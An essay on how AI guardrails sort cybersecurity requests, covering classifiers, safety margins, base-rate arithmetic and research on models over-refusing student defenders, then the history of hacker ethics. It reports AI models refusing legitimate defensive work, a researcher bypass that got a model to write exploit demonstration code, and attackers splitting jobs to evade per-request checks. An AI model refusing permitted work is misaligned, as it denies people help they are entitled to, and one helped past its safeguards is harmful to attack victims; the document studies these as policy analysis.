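# What AI guardrail design can learn from the history of hacker culture

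## What hackers, guardrails and security exploration are

Security exploration means finding out how computers, programs and networks work, and how to make them do things their makers never intended. People do it for a living, for fun or to steal. They learn much the same facts and use many of the same tools, so companies, courts and police have looked for ways to tell curiosity from attack since the 1980s. AI developers now face the same problem. People ask AI models how to scan a network, whether a piece of code has a security flaw, or how a famous break-in worked, and the developer has to decide in advance which of these requests the model will help with. Guardrails are the measures that enforce those decisions.

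The word "hacker" has a friendly sense and a hostile one. Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (2007) dates the friendly sense to about 1960 and defines it as someone with a strong interest in computers who enjoys learning about them and experimenting with them. The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, lists "malicious meddler" last in its entry for *hacker*, marks it as deprecated and gives "cracker" as the correct word. Malkin's *Internet Users' Glossary* (1996) made the same correction, but most of the public never adopted it. The hostile sense is nearly as old as the friendly one, so it was not simply a later corruption by journalists. *First Published Use of the Term "Hacker" in the Context of Computing* reproduces a 1963 report from MIT's student newspaper about "hackers" who tied up the phone lines to Harvard and charged long-distance calls to a radar installation.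 In the 1980s, arrests, new computer-crime laws and the film *WarGames* made the hostile sense the familiar one. Helen Nissenbaum's *Hackers and the contested ontology of cyberspace* (2004) argued that this shift owed more to changes in context than to changes in hacking itself. The older sense is more useful for the sorting problem because it leaves open whether a given hacker has done anything wrong.

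### The basic terms, on a home router

A home router connects a household's phones and laptops to the internet. It is also a small computer that runs network services, which are programs that wait for other machines to contact them. The service that matters most for security is usually the settings page, which the owner opens in a browser and unlocks with an administrator password. Many routers also have a "remote management" feature that makes the settings reachable from the internet. Joint Base San Antonio, a US military base, tells router owners to switch it off.

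Programs offer services through numbered ports, and a computer has 65,536 of them for the most common type of connection. A port scan tries to connect to a set of ports to find which ones lead to a service. Nmap is a free and widely used scanner that, according to its *Port Scanning Basics*, tries 1,000 ports on a machine by default and sorts them into states. An open port has a program accepting connections, a closed port has none, and a filtered port is behind a firewall that keeps the scanner from finding out. The same port can look open from inside the house and filtered from across the internet. A basic scan doesn't identify the program behind a port. *Network Service Scanning*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalog of attack techniques, notes that people infer the program from the port's number, because common services usually use the same numbers. A scan of the router might therefore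 yield a line such as "port 80 open, probably a web page". At that point the person scanning has not logged in, read a file or changed a setting.

A vulnerability is a flaw that could let someone break a system's security. Suppose the router's programmers required a password for the settings page but forgot to require one for the page that exports all the settings as a file. The missing check is the vulnerability. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability, and here it could be as simple as typing the export page's address into a browser. Other exploits take experts months to develop. An intruder can get in just as well with a factory password that the owner never changed, although that mistake is the owner's.

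In April 2026 the FBI warned that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had compromised routers in homes and small offices. The GRU had taken over a wide pool of victims indiscriminately, then filtered them for information about the military, government and critical infrastructure. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, advised owners to change default passwords, turn off remote management from the internet, install updates and replace devices that no longer receive them. To confirm that remote management is off, an owner has to check the router from outside, ordinarily with a port scan. Security people call such tools and knowledge dual use because they are useful for both defense and attack.

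The last basic term is authorization, which is permission from someone entitled to give it. Under Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, access to a program or data is unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control access "of the kind in question" and has no consent from anyone who is. Permission therefore covers particular kinds of access, so a guest with the Wi-Fi password can be allowed to use the connection but not to open the router's settings page. The definition does not depend on motive or damage, so a neighbor who logs in to the router uninvited to replace a weak password lacks authorization just as a thief does.

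The GRU case shows how hard it is to judge an intrusion by the technical act alone. FOX 2 Detroit's *FBI offers urgent guidance on securing home routers* describes a US government operation on the affected TP-Link routers to shut the Russians out. The government said in court documents that it had tested the operation extensively and that, apart from blocking the GRU, the operation neither harmed the routers' normal functions nor collected their users' content. Both the spies and the officials had accessed strangers' routers. The officials differed in their purpose and in the court process behind their operation, but an engineer looking only at the routers' traffic could easily have missed both differences.

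### The ladder of exploration

With these terms it is possible to lay out what security explorers do as a ladder of five steps, from the least intrusive to the most:

1. **Learning how something works.** Reading about routers, login pages and old vulnerabilities.
2. **Testing one's own system.** Scanning the router at home, or trying a published exploit on it.
3. **Looking at someone else's system from outside.** Scanning a neighbor's router without trying to get in.
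4. **Entering it.** Using a factory password or an exploit to open the neighbor's settings page.
5. **Taking or damaging something.** Copying passwords, redirecting the household's traffic, or disabling the device.

Few people would ban the first step or defend the fifth. The dispute over AI models, like the one over the hackers of the 1980s, is about at which step to stop a person, and on what evidence. Stopping people early blocks many who would have gone no further, including the router owner who was trying to follow the NSA's advice, but stopping them later may come after the harm is done.

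The evidence is thinnest at the third step. Nmap's *Legal Issues*, a guide by the scanner's author, estimates that at least 90% of network scanning is uncontroversial, and says people rarely get into trouble for scanning their own machines or networks they administer. The controversy begins with other people's networks. The guide says someone might scan these to find a printer, to see what operating system a favorite website runs, or to check on a company before giving it a credit card number. The scan may also be reconnaissance for a break-in. "The remote administrators rarely know your true intentions," the guide notes. Shirey similarly defines a probe as an attempt to access a system in order to learn about it, for either offensive or defensive purposes.

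Permission is the clearest evidence, and Nmap's creator urges people to get it in writing before they scan. Permission can also cover some steps and not others. For example, the Nmap project keeps a public machine that anyone may scan for practice, but they may not try exploits on it. Later conduct is also strong evidence, because an exploit soon after a scan leaves little doubt about what the scan was for, but by then the person has already reached the fourth step. A stated purpose is available earlier, but anyone can make one up.

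Authorization is also independent of the steps on the ladder. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it, so these testers routinely work on the fourth step with the owner's permission. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in July 2026 that activities such as developing exploits are part of security professionals' daily work, and that only context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorization, separates legitimate cases from harmful ones. That seems right, and it is a problem for any rule based only on the act. It is also a problem for amateurs, who usually have no contract to show.

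### What an AI guardrail is

A guardrail is any measure that limits what an AI system will say or do. Three kinds matter for security questions. They are easiest to tell apart on a single request, such as a user asking for code to bypass a particular router's login page.

A trained refusal is part of the model. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining such requests, so it refuses instead of writing the code. A classifier is a separate AI system that reads the request or the answer and decides whether to allow, flag or block it. It can stop the router code even when the model would have written it. Access rules determine who may use which model and which of the other guardrails apply to them. For example, verified security professionals in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program meet fewer blocks, while everyday secure programming needs no verification.

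OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows that the three kinds of guardrail work separately. Daybreak is the company's program for approved defenders. Passing the access check for its first tier removes the automatic screening of security requests, but the general model is still trained to refuse some of them, such as requests to break into live production systems as a test. OpenAI therefore trained another version of the model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less, and limited it to a second tier.

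Guardrails can also be the main difference between two products. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos and Claude Fable 5.2 share the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, and only vetted organizations can get Mythos. Both have the underlying hacking ability, and Anthropic has chosen who may use it.

Asking how router logins fail belongs on the first step of the ladder, whoever asks. But the answer may help someone on the second step or someone about to attempt the fourth, and the developer of a guardrail often has little besides the wording of the conversation to tell them apart. A network administrator who notices a scan at least knows whose network it is. When someone pastes a router's address into a chat window and calls it "my router", the model usually cannot check that claim.

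### Why the question is pressing, and what history can add

For most of the history of hacking, curious people got help from books, programs or patient friends. By the end of 2026, they can ask a system that finds and exploits real vulnerabilities by itself. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found two unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. An attacker could use the first to read and overwrite memory, then the second to escape the compartment meant to contain such damage. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the flaws and reported them to Google, which fixed them. The same model found more than 400 vulnerabilities in the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system, each of which could help an intruder gain greater privileges. The models have kept improving since. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery,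 a cybersecurity test named after the public catalog of known vulnerabilities, up from 78.3% for the previous version.

Results like these make mistakes in either direction more harmful. A stranger who could never have written a working exploit may get one if a guardrail is too loose. But an overly tight guardrail deprives that kernel's maintainers of a way to find its flaws before someone else does, and students and hobbyists of a good teacher.

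History may help in deciding how an AI system should treat a person who explores security out of curiosity, with no employer, client or credential to point to. Community norms, labels for good and bad hackers, limits on tools, legal boundaries, disclosure rules and paid rewards for reporting flaws were all attempts to sort the same mix of people, and most lasted long enough for us to see where they failed.

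That record supports only limited conclusions, however, because the danger of a given piece of help depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. In its example, a user tricks a model into finding the flaw despite its guardrails. This would have been a serious lapse in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so Anthropic's scale rates the capability added by the same help at zero today. Judgments about old hacking tools likewise apply to those tools in their own time. Past alarm over a tool that turned out to be mostly harmless is weak evidence that a much stronger one is harmless now. It is equally weak evidence for permanent limits, since a capability that looks alarming in 2026 may be in every free scanner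 by 2030.

The record is also skewed, because it consists largely of people who got caught, got sued or became famous. It leaves out the teenager who scanned the family router, learned something and did nothing further, as well as the intruder nobody noticed. Another difference is that an AI model can now supply much of the skill that hackers once needed themselves. A port scanner only listed open ports, and whoever ran it still had to find the flaw, write the exploit and decide to use it. Each step took skill and time, which stopped many people whom no rule would have stopped.

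## How AI guardrails sort security requests

### One request, step by step

Suppose the owner of a home router downloads its firmware (the software that runs it) and asks Claude Fable 5.1 to look for security flaws. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, which the company released to the public in September, an automated check called a probe screens all traffic. It examines the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a conversation, and flags anything that appears to concern cybersecurity. A classifier, which is itself a language model, then checks whatever the probe flags, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

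If the request gets through, Fable answers it, unless its own training leads it to refuse. If the request is blocked, most of Anthropic's products pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and Anthropic says it informs the user whenever this happens. The router's owner then gets whatever help Opus 4.8 can and will give. Anthropic also keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

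Fable's classifier would probably block this request. Since September it has let anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, but it still blocks searches of compiled binaries, the machine-readable files produced from source code. Anthropic regards searching binaries as more common among attackers, but concedes that some people do it for innocuous reasons. Our hobbyist is one of those people, because router firmware usually comes in compiled form. A volunteer with the same skills and curiosity who wanted to search an open-source project's code would get Fable's help.

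Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of exchanges that break its rules, along with variations that resemble attempts to trick the system, rather than giving it a list of forbidden words. The company gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts by itself over many steps, because these make widespread abuse possible. On Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, the safeguards fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, the fallback model. In effect, the public can get no more hacking help from Fable than from the fallback model.

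### Anthropic's four categories

In July 2026 Anthropic published the categories it trains these classifiers to tell apart. The table gives its intentions for Fable 5, the model it was then releasing.

| Category | Intended treatment | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Block all of it | Ransomware, evading antivirus software, moving stolen data off a victim's machines |
| High-risk dual use | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors | Penetration testing, bug bounty work, writing exploits, guessing passwords |
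| Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find, testing encryption protocols |
| Benign use | Allow it, apart from mistakes | Debugging, setting up a firewall, taking malware apart to study it, asking about historical vulnerabilities |

The categories depend on how much a task helps attackers compared with defenders, so some lawful work is prohibited. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly evade antivirus software and copy data out of networks in their own tests, but it prohibits both because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm. Small differences between tasks can also change the category. For example, taking malware apart is classed as benign, but debugging it is prohibited.

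The guardrails work well for a curious person exploring the basics, because the benign category covers security education, news, old vulnerabilities and anything a textbook or Wikipedia would explain. Scanning other people's public systems counts as low-risk dual use. Anthropic blocks much of that category, although it says it does not find it highly concerning. Bug bounty work is in the high-risk category, even though the company running the bounty has invited strangers to look for flaws. The classifier usually cannot confirm the invitation.

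The scheme also leaves out ownership, which the ladder takes into account. Trying a published exploit on one's own router is the second step of the ladder, and using it on a neighbor's router is the fourth, but Anthropic's categories sort by technique, so both count as exploitation and are therefore high-risk. Some of the tinkering that draws teenagers into the subject, such as game modding, cheating in games and web scraping, is outside the scope of the cybersecurity classifiers, though Anthropic says other classifiers block some of the activities on its out-of-scope list.

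Anthropic set the limit for vulnerability finding by comparison with other tools, as in its Log4Shell example. Fable 5 was meant to help find flaws that other widely available models could find and block searches for any others. The limit therefore changes as other models improve, which makes it hard for users to predict what Fable 5 will do.

### The safety margin

Security requests range from harmless to dangerous. If a developer starts blocking exactly where the danger begins, the model will answer some dangerous requests that look slightly safer than they are. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company therefore also blocks requests just short of that point, which it believes are probably benign. These requests make up the safety margin. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected the blocks to frustrate people but accepted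 this in order to make the model's other abilities widely available.

The margin also limits the damage when someone gets past the classifier. Many bypasses unlock only one narrow behavior, and if that behavior lies inside the margin, the bypass is nearly harmless. Anthropic says this happened in June 2026, when Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government put export controls on the model three days after its release. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then tested weaker models on the same material and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

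Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique even though, by its own account, the bypass had exposed nothing a weaker model couldn't do. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic says it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Government pressure may have made this tradeoff hard to avoid, but the decision suggests that the size of a safety margin depends on more than technical estimates of risk.

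The system card for Fable 5.1 says that Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" because the model was more capable, but it also reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. These changes seem to conflict, and the definition of a false positive may partly explain why. The card counts only blocked uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", so a harmless request that Anthropic blocks on purpose might not count. In June, Anthropic had called such deliberate blocks false positives. That broader definition is more useful to users, because a harmless request is blocked either way. According to the card, Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, says that Anthropic is keeping strong cybersecurity safeguards on the public model.

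The margin also affects people who have no interest in security. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) pointed to a footnote in Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1. The cyber safeguards lowered the model's score by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done by typing commands, and according to paddo the tasks involved no hacking.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

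Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the requests it blocks. In a hypothetical example, a developer receives 1,000,000 security requests, 1,000 (0.1%) of them malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. It therefore blocks 950 malicious requests and 49,950 legitimate ones, so fewer than 2% of its blocks are correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are malicious, *s* the share of malicious requests the classifier catches, and *f* the share of legitimate requests it blocks, then the share of blocked requests that are malicious is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table shows results for different values of *p*, *s* and *f*, again for 1,000,000 requests.

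| Malicious share | Malicious requests caught | Legitimate requests blocked | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 5% | 1,000 | 49,950 | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16.1% |
| 10% | 95% | 5% | 95,000 | 45,000 | 67.9% |

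The result depends mostly on how rarely the classifier stops legitimate users and how common attackers are. Catching every attacker barely changes it. The same classifier would seem a poor choice for a classroom but a sensible one for a service that criminals had taken over.

A guardrail whose blocks are mostly wrong isn't necessarily too strict. Suppose the developer loosens the classifier in the first row, so that it wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests instead of 5%, but now catches only 80% of the malicious ones. It then lets through another 39,960 legitimate requests and another 150 malicious ones, or about 266 legitimate requests for each malicious one. Whether this is a good trade depends on what the people who sent those 150 requests do with the answers. It probably is if they mostly deface a few web pages, but probably isn't if one of them shuts down a hospital. A fallback model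 also makes wrong blocks less harmful, because the user still gets an answer, though a worse one.

Real figures are scarcer. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks, covers biology and chemistry as well as security, and is a share of all sessions, whatever their subject, so a practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK was wrong to treat it as a false-positive rate. If one session in 25 concerned security, every one of those could have ended in a fallback and the average could still have been only 4%. The practitioner's own testing is more informative about false positives. It found that legitimate security prompts set off the guardrails significantly more often than the 5% figure had suggested, and that ordinary terms such as "CVE", the label for a publicly cataloged vulnerability, frequently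 did so.

Outside measurements also go out of date quickly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which tested Fable 5 on harmless academic questions and used Opus 4.8 as the comparison, warns at the start that its rates are a snapshot. The classifier runs on Anthropic's servers, so the company can retune it without changing the model.

### What happened to student defenders

Measuring wrong refusals requires requests that are known to be legitimate. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) uses prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. It analyzes 2,390 prompts that students wrote while under attack, along with the answers of three 2024 models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Software searched the answers for phrases typical of refusals, such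 as statements of inability and warnings about misuse.

The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing at least one of eleven attack-related terms, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the others. This is a problem for defenders, who can hardly discuss an attack without using such terms.

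More surprisingly, the models refused students more often when they mentioned their authorization. They refused 21.8% of prompts with phrases such as "blue team", the usual name for defenders in an exercise, and 11.6% of prompts without them. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may lead the model to treat the request as sensitive, or that the model may have learned to associate such claims with people trying to trick it. Either explanation could be true. Attackers do make such claims, but honest students also make them when they explain their situation, as a teacher would advise.

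The refusal rates by task are also hard to justify. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (tightening a computer's settings against attack), even though it is one of the most clearly defensive tasks. They refused 34.3% of requests about analyzing malware, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities, 18.9% about responding to incidents and none about reading logs.

Campbell and colleagues then tried to predict the refusals. They scored each prediction method by the chance that it ranks a random refused prompt above a random answered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A method using only attack terms and authorization claims scored 0.572, while one using a numerical representation of each prompt's overall meaning scored 0.827. The models were evidently responding to a general resemblance to harmful requests, with single words only part of that resemblance. This fits the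 results by task, since a question about how an intruder stays hidden in a system resembles a request to do it.

Most of the comparisons are correlations between different prompts, and those that mention exploits may be refused because they also ask for riskier things. One student, for example, wanted a program to try default passwords on every web application on a network. That was legitimate in training for a competition, but a developer might reasonably refuse it to a stranger. The software also overcounted refusals. In a check of 200 answers, it labeled 50% as refusals, while human readers labeled only 35%, so the true rates are probably lower than reported.

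The evidence on authorization is a little better, because Campbell and colleagues also rewrote prompts to remove the authorization claims. The refusal rate then fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. A model may answer the same prompt differently on a second try, though, and they report no rerun of the unchanged prompts, so it is unclear how much of the fall was chance. Their most dramatic figure is a 50.0% refusal rate for prompts with both an attack term and an authorization claim, but the published percentages imply that this group held only about ten prompts.

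Newer models may behave quite differently. Anthropic's September 2026 system card reported that Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics. It also accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5, which Anthropic treated as a fault. If this is true of newer models generally, the claim that worked against a student in 2024 might now help, and an attacker could make it just as easily. The separate classifier would then do more of the sorting, and we can learn little about the classifier from results on the older models' trained refusals.

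### Judging the request or the person

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes to avoid the problem by ignoring what people say about themselves. Most of the team works at Irregular, an AI security company. Their central example is a request to search a company's cloud storage for files whose names suggest passwords, copy them elsewhere and delete the last day's activity logs. They gave three leading models two versions of this request, with identical actions but different preambles, and all three refused one version and carried out the other.

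Their framework rates the technical content of a request on five properties. Security experts developed the properties by comparing pairs of similar requests that seemed to deserve different answers. They rated the cloud request as follows.

| Property | What it measures | Cloud request |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful |
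| Offensive Risk | The expected harm if the user means to attack | Medium |
| Technical Complexity | The expertise the answer would supply | Low to moderate |
| Defensive Benefit | How far the answer could improve someone's security | Limited |
| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | How often honest users ask for such a thing | Low |

The first property is easiest to see in a series of requests about the same private code. Checking the code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and checking it for common vulnerabilities contributes a little. Writing an exploit for any vulnerabilities found contributes meaningfully, and finding vulnerable targets online and running the exploit against them is nearly the whole attack. This sequence closely resembles the ladder of exploration, except that its steps are ordered by the model's share of the work.

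The other properties distinguish between requests that a list of techniques would group together. Linder and colleagues compare a request to make a script run whenever someone logs in to Windows with a request to make software load whenever a Cisco Meraki network device starts. Both fall under the same technique in MITRE ATT&CK. But administrators set up Windows startup scripts all the time, and antivirus software is likely to catch a malicious one. The Cisco request is rarer, requires expertise and targets devices with weaker detection, so the framework rates it as riskier.

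The framework leaves developers to decide how to turn the ratings into a policy. The strictest example in the paper allows only requests with low Offensive Risk and at least moderate Defensive Benefit. This would disadvantage curious people, because none of the five properties measures the value of learning. Taken literally, the policy would also refuse to convert a folder of pictures from one format to another, because the paper rates that task as having negligible Defensive Benefit. A policy that used the same ratings but allowed any request with low risk and a small contribution to an attack would suit hobbyists much better.

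Campbell and colleagues call for models that reason about intent and authorization. They conclude that users can't establish intent simply by stating it, and they want models to consider more of the conversation. They also point out that authorization in real security work is explicit and auditable. Linder and colleagues suggest giving users more access as they verify who they are. Both groups distrust unsupported claims, and they differ mainly over how much a model could learn from context.

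When a user is a stranger with no credentials, judging the content of the request seems the better default, because a false claim is easy to make. Linder and colleagues pass over an exception. An admission of bad intent is much better evidence than a claim of good intent, because hardly anyone has a reason to fake it. If a user says the router belongs to a neighbor who mustn't find out, a model should take that into account. So a model isn't necessarily inconsistent if it refuses a request with an openly malicious preamble and answers the same request without one. In the cloud example, the worrying result is that the models carried out the other version, given how the experts had rated the actions themselves.

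Linder and colleagues acknowledge that judging requests one at a time can miss an attacker who divides a job into pieces that each contribute little. They cite GTG-1002, a 2025 espionage campaign that used Anthropic's models, as an example. Experts also disagreed about some ratings, and nobody has yet shown that software can assign them reliably. The fifth property reintroduces intent statistically, by treating requests that honest users seldom make as weak signs of malice. Hobbyists often make unusual requests, so this property may count against them.

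### How cautious to be

SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* cited public reports by security researchers that Fable 5, released in June 2026, blocked benign work. Among them was Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, published in August, argued that refusals hurt professionals who are responding to an incident. When a model refuses to explain a working exploit or analyze malware, an analyst has to do the job by hand, which gives the intruder more time.

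In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (July 1, 2026), Joshua Saxe argues that restricting the use of AI models for cybersecurity makes people less safe overall. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their own software before releasing it. Attackers can use open-weight models, which Saxe estimates are only a few months behind closed ones, and they have good reason to avoid a service whose staff watch for abuse. Saxe would therefore make the strongest closed models widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to misuse.

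This argument is strong for skilled attackers, who Saxe says can already get into any organization they want, but weaker for unskilled ones. Unskilled attackers have the most to gain from a model that supplies the expertise they lack, and they are the least able to adapt an open-weight model themselves. Even a few months' lead may matter when a model can find flaws that no other can. Etay Maor of Cato Networks, a security company, told SC Media that Fable's protections were "speed bumps rather than barricades". Such protections could be enough to stop a novice attacker, but they would be just as likely to stop a beginner with no bad intentions.

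Anthropic's first reason is that people can make money from cyberattacks, so it expects determined attempts to get past the safeguards. It doubts that any developer can prevent every bypass, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. It also wanted to release Fable soon, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have kept the model from everyone, including the great majority who never ask about security.

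*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends that choice on the grounds that users who fall back to Opus in 5% of cases would otherwise have had Opus in 100% of them. This defense seems right for most people, but it is less comforting to those mainly interested in security, who may get the fallback model far more often than the average user. They are no worse off than before Fable existed, although they get little of the improvement in the subject they came to learn.

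## Hacker norms and the white, gray and black hats

Long before there were classifiers or computer-crime laws, hackers judged one another by informal rules about which systems to enter, what to leave alone once inside and whom to teach. In the 1990s, some hackers popularized the white, gray and black hat labels, which helped outsiders understand these distinctions. Under the informal rules, hackers were generous to curious people without credentials, the same kind of people AI developers now find hardest to classify.

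### The hacker ethic at MIT

Steven Levy's *Hackers, Heroes of the Computer Revolution* (1984) describes the students who gathered around the TX-0, a computer at MIT, in the late 1950s. They booked it by the hour, often in the middle of the night, and improved one another's programs. Levy condensed their attitudes into six precepts, which he called the hacker ethic:

1. Nobody should limit access to computers, or to anything else that could teach people how the world works.
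2. All information should be free.
3. Mistrust authority and promote decentralization.
4. Judge hackers by their hacking, and ignore "bogus criteria such as degrees, age, race, or position".
5. People can create art and beauty on a computer.
6. Computers can change people's lives for the better.

The students never wrote such a list themselves. According to Levy, they agreed on it silently, and some of it was practical. The TX-0 came with almost no software, so its users kept their programming tools in a drawer by the console, where anyone could take and improve them.

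The fourth precept determined who could join the group. The TX-0 hackers accepted Peter Deutsch, who was twelve, although the graduate students outside their group did not. People with impressive credentials had to prove themselves at the console like everyone else. Levy doubts that the hackers did this out of any special goodness. They cared about what a person could add to hacking, and they could learn little about that from a degree.

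The first precept caused trouble from the start. Levy imagines a hacker who opens the control box of a badly timed traffic light to make it work better, and says that a perfect hacker world would welcome the attempt. Several of the TX-0 hackers belonged to MIT's model railroad club, whose members went out after dark to take the parts they needed from wherever they were stored. The members were honest in other matters and did not consider this stealing. Levy calls their attitude "a willful blindness". The ethic focused on what people should be free to learn and hardly addressed who owned the things they learned from.

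This gap mattered little on the TX-0, where the hackers were welcome. The security researcher Dorothy Denning noted in *Concerning Hackers Who Break into Computer Systems* (1990) that the precepts came from a setting where the computers were research machines and the information was software. When later hackers applied the same precepts to telephone networks and company computers, they had an excuse for entering without permission.

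### What the underground allowed

By the 1980s a teenager with a modem could reach other people's computers by telephone. Hackers met on bulletin boards, computers that callers dialed to leave messages and files. Their best-known statement of purpose was *The Conscience of a Hacker* (The Mentor, 1986), published in the underground magazine *Phrack*. Schneier on Security's *1980s Hacker Manifesto* (2026), a post marking the essay's fortieth anniversary, identifies The Mentor as Loyd Blankenship.

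The Mentor wrote the manifesto shortly after being arrested. It describes a bright pupil, bored by teachers who explain fractions for the fifteenth time, who discovers a machine that does what it is told and doesn't dislike anyone. The pupil then finds a community through the phone line. "My crime is that of curiosity," The Mentor wrote. The manifesto is a moving account of why people hack, but it sets no limits on what they may do. Curiosity is also not the only motive in this classic defense of it, since the manifesto defends using phone service without paying because the service would be cheap if greedy companies didn't run it.

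Other texts set limits on what hackers should do. The Jargon File defines *hacker ethic* as either a duty to share expertise and software, or the belief that breaking into systems for fun and exploration is acceptable if the intruder commits no theft, vandalism or breach of confidentiality. It describes the second belief as controversial, since some people see any break-in as like breaking into a house. It also says that some regarded it as the height of hacker courtesy to break in and then explain to the system's operator how to close the hole, preferably by email from an account with full control of the system.

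The hackers Denning interviewed set roughly the same limits. Denning spoke with nine, aged 17 to 28, and corresponded with the editor of an underground magazine. They said it was wrong to cause damage, commit fraud, read confidential information about individuals or break into hospital systems. One wrote that disabling the command for deleting files was among the first things he did on a new system. But they saw nothing wrong with entering many other systems, using idle computers or copying system files to learn. Denning did not present this as a scientific study, and hackers who agree to talk to a security researcher are probably more scrupulous than average.

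*Is there a Hacker Ethic for 90s Hackers?* by Steven Mizrach looks for such rules in 29 texts from the underground. Their writers condemned destroying data, selling pirated software, taking without contributing, reading other people's mail, informing on fellow hackers and bragging. Mizrach chose the texts for their relevance, and they include the manifesto and the Jargon File entry, so they are better evidence of what hackers told each other than of how they behaved.

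Some of these rules protected computer owners, and others protected only hackers. The eleven rules for beginners in *A Novice's Guide To Hacking (1989 Edition)* (The Mentor, 1988) include both kinds. The first forbids intentional damage to any system. The second forbids altering system files, except as needed to escape detection or get back in later. Seven of the other nine are about not getting caught. The second rule's exception is broad enough to let a "harmless" visitor falsify the system's records and leave a hidden entrance behind. Mizrach compared this to borrowing a car and having a set of keys made to borrow it again at will.

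Newcomers learned from files like The Mentor's, from bulletin boards and from each other. One of Denning's hackers belonged to a study group whose members each specialized in a subject, wrote it up and taught the rest. The Mentor encouraged beginners to ask more experienced hackers for help, but warned that some questions would go unanswered. Certain telephone-company systems were off limits to beginners because they would get caught or "screw it up for others". Some of Denning's hackers thought it unethical to give passwords to anyone who might do damage.

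Hackers wanted information to be free, but they still rationed the most dangerous parts of it by judging the person who asked. The Mentor advised hackers to be wary of sharing with people whose name, occupation and voice they didn't know. This advice was motivated by fear of the police, but it probably also meant newcomers had to become known before they could learn much.

### Spafford's objection

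Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, rejected the idea of a harmless break-in. In *Are Computer Hacker Break-ins Ethical?* (1990), he proposed judging an act by whether it would be sensible for everyone to do it, whatever its results in a particular case. Nobody can foresee all the results of a break-in, so Spafford thought a rule based on results would be useless to someone deciding whether to commit one. He allowed for emergencies, such as breaking into a computer to get medical data needed to save a life when nobody authorized was available, but he still considered the break-in a wrong, committed to prevent a greater one.

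His best argument holds even if one rejects that theory of ethics. Suppose an administrator discovers that a stranger has been inside an important system. The stranger says he was "just looking", but an intruder who had done damage would say the same. The administrator therefore has to assume the worst and check the whole system for changes, which takes a lot of work even if nothing was changed. If such visits were common, administrators would spend all their time checking and could never fully trust the results.

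Richard Pethia of the Computer Emergency Response Team, which helped sites recover from break-ins, told Denning that his team seldom saw malicious damage. The break-ins were still disruptive, because the people running the systems wanted to be sure nothing had been damaged. The team advised them to reload the system's software from secure backups and change every password.

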